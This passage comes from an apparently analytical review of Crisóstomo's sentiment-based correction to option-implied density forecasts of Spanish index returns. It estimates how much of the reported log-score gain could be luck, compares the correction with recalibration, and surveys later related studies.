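The correction to the mean is too small to affect the log score much. With an interest rate of 4% and a forecast spread of 8%, the low setting moves the mean by about 0.02 times the spread at the midpoint of the trigger zone. Over 32 months, shifts of this size would typically change the total log score by about 0.1 points in either direction.

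The tail correction is also weak if it applies to returns and the tails are the outer 5% on each side. In the previous section's example month, a θ3 of 1 lowered the density of a 20% fall by about 8%. The correction would have reduced the forecast's score by 0.08 log points if that fall had happened, and would have barely changed it if the outcome had been between the tails. Most of the 39 months with a tail correction must have had outcomes between the tails, so the correction is unlikely to have added more than a few tenths of a point over those months.

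That leaves the 15 months with a corrected spread. If the forecast is normal and the outcome falls $z$ spreads from the mean, multiplying the spread by θ2 changes the log score by

$$d = -\ln\theta_2 + \frac{z^2}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\theta_2^2}\right).$$

The table gives the change at the largest corrections each setting allows.

| Spread multiplied by | Outcome at the mean | 1 spread away | 2 spreads away | 3 spreads away |
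|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 (low setting) | −0.18 | −0.03 | +0.43 | +1.19 |
| 0.83 (low setting) | +0.18 | −0.04 | −0.70 | −1.80 |
| 1.50 (high setting) | −0.41 | −0.13 | +0.71 | +2.10 |
| 0.67 (high setting) | +0.41 | −0.22 | −2.10 | −5.22 |

If heavy trading widened one month's forecast as far as the low setting allows, and the outcome then fell three spreads from the mean, that month alone would add more than the average gain for the entire sample. Trading volume triggered the spread correction, so the result may depend mainly on whether volume happened to be high before a few large market moves.

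The pattern across γ supports this explanation. At a γ of 4, the lognormal forecast's mean is already too high, since the best γ for that density is about 1.6. Most of the mean and tail corrections raise the mean further, which should make the forecast worse. Yet the gains are largest there, averaging 1.31 points, compared with 0.87 at a γ of zero. A wider spread would produce this pattern, because it reduces the penalty for a forecast centred in the wrong place.

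The same formula gives a rough estimate of how large a change luck alone could produce. If the original forecasts were right and each triggered month was equally likely to fall anywhere in the trigger zone, the total change from eight narrowed and seven widened months would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 log points in the low setting and 1.5 in the high one. The actual average gains, 1.12 and 0.97, are 1.9 and 0.7 times these standard deviations. Share returns have fatter tails than a normal distribution, which increases the role of chance. If their kurtosis were 5, the ratios would fall to about 1.3 and 0.5. All four ratios are below the usual threshold of 1.96, although the 1.9 in the low setting is close.

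Crisóstomo does not report an equal-accuracy test, such as Amisano and Giacomini's, which would replace this estimate with one based on the actual monthly differences. A column with the standard deviation of those differences would have been enough.

The high correction setting gained slightly less on average than the low one and beat it for only seven of the 15 forecasts. Doubling a small correction that points in the right direction should nearly double the gain, so either the low setting is already close to the right size or the corrections are right in some months and wrong in others. A breakdown by month and by type of correction could show which.

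### Estimated risk aversion and recalibration

As a robustness check, Crisóstomo replaced the fixed values of γ with monthly estimates from Bakshi and Madan's method. The low setting raised the Integrated Forecast Score by 0.03 to 0.11 for four of the five densities and left the fifth, Variance Gamma, unchanged to two decimal places. The high setting raised the score for the same four and lowered it for Variance Gamma. The average log score rose by 0.94 points and CRPS fell by 0.005.

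These runs show that the gain does not depend on choosing γ in advance. But they use the same outcomes, 72 months and corrections as the main test, so they mostly repeat its evidence.

The comparison with recalibration is more informative because the two methods use different information. The next table gives the average change in the Integrated Forecast Score for the five densities at each γ. The recalibration figure at γ = 0 is approximate.

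| γ | Uncorrected score | Recalibration | Sentiment, low setting | Sentiment, high setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | about +0.09 | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| 2 | 0.68 | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| 4 | 0.36 | −0.05 | +0.06 | +0.06 |

Recalibration did better overall than the sentiment correction when the starting forecast was risk-neutral. Crisóstomo attributes this to recalibration removing risk aversion as well as sentiment. Most of the advantage came from the Breeden–Litzenberger density, whose score rose by 0.34, while recalibration did worse than the sentiment correction for Bates and Variance Gamma. For forecasts that were already risk-adjusted, the sentiment correction did better at both values of γ.

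Across all 15 forecasts, recalibration raised the p-values of the calibration tests much more than the sentiment correction did. For the Berkowitz test, the increase was 0.18 with recalibration and 0.011 with the sentiment correction. But recalibration also worsened the forecasts' scores, lowering the log score by 0.89 points and raising CRPS by 0.014. The recalibrated forecasts therefore looked better calibrated but gave less probability to what happened.

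The comparison somewhat favored the sentiment correction. To compare the two methods on the same dates, Crisóstomo recalibrated the forecasts only in the 72 months when a sentiment signal fired. Those dates suit the sentiment correction by design, whereas recalibration is meant to remove a steady bias from every forecast. In 1996, recalibration could also draw on at most 13 earlier forecasts, too few to estimate the flexible curve that the paper uses. Shackleton and colleagues found clear gains from recalibrating all their S&P 500 forecasts, with much longer daily records to learn from. In the Spanish data, the sentiment correction beat a restricted version of recalibration, but how it would do against a full version or the simpler two-parameter curve remains open.

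### The case for the correction

The strongest point in the correction's favour is that its formulas were fixed before scoring and used only past data on each date. If its three parameters had been fitted to the outcomes, a gain of 1.05 points would not be evidence, because such fitting typically gains more than that by chance. A correction that used no outcomes would be expected to lose a little if the original forecasts were right. The gain is therefore some evidence for the correction, provided knowledge of the period did not influence the choice of signals and thresholds.

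Crisóstomo relies mainly on the consistency of the gains, which appear for nearly every model, score, value of γ and setting. This consistency rules out the possibility that the result is an accident of a particular option model. It can't rule out luck in the months sampled, because if the correction happened to widen the densities before one large move, most of the forecasts would improve together. The two scores also tend to agree, because an outcome near the peak of a density improves both. The 28 gains in 30 cases are therefore closer to one independent result than to 30, and that result favours the correction by odds of about three to one.

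The version published in the *Journal of Futures Markets* in 2021 adds a trading strategy, which Crisóstomo presents as evidence that investors can profit from behavioural biases. Profits would strengthen the case, especially if they remained after trading costs such as the gap between bid and ask prices. But they would not show that the investors on the other side of the trades were making a mistake. The same doubt applies to the strategy that Félix and colleagues built on the price of fear.

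### Later work

No published study appears to have applied the correction to another index or to outcomes after 2016. The only paper that the research database IDEAS lists as citing Crisóstomo's *Estimating real word probabilities* (spelled as on IDEAS) is a 2023 study by Liu, Wang and Sui of risk appetite and options on China's SSE 50 index. Crisóstomo covered the subject again in a doctoral thesis, *Forecasting realized densities* (2022, under the name Crisostomo Ayala), which compares historical, risk-neutral, risk-adjusted and sentiment-based forecasts. Crisóstomo's later working papers on IDEAS deal with other risks, including those that climate policy poses to investment funds and the deterioration of nature poses to companies.

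*Relative Investor Sentiment Measurement* (Gao, Koedijk and colleagues, 2022) builds a measure of sentiment from option-implied standard deviations under real-world and risk-neutral probabilities. It treats the risk-neutral world as the one without cognitive error, which makes sentiment easy to measure but counts any risk premium as sentiment. A forecaster would still have to turn this measure into a correction and test it on outcomes.

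Arvanitis, McGee and Post (2025) also start from an existing density when they forecast monthly S&P 500 returns, and they refine it with current market prices and the restrictions that pricing theory places on them. But their method doesn't require the forecaster to decide which market signals reveal a mistake.

Any such correction should be interpreted with caution because, as Brown and colleagues warn in their oil study, forecast errors in option-implied densities may come from trading frictions or the statistical method rather than misguided beliefs. They could set frictions aside because oil options trade with almost no gap between bid and ask prices. They also compared three ways of building the density, two of which proved almost equally accurate. Neither safeguard is available for the Spanish index, where some forecast dates have only eight option quotes and the five ways of building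 the density differ by far more than the correction gains.

More data from Spain alone would help only slowly. The ten years after 2016 add about 120 months. At the earlier rate, about 34 of them would trigger a correction, and only about seven would involve the spread. If the average gain per month stayed the same, the total gain would be about half a log point. The period includes the pandemic crash of March 2020, but a test that depended on that one month would have the same weakness as the original. Applying the formulas unchanged to several indices would add more corrected months, but they would not all be independent, because volatility tends to jump in many markets at once.
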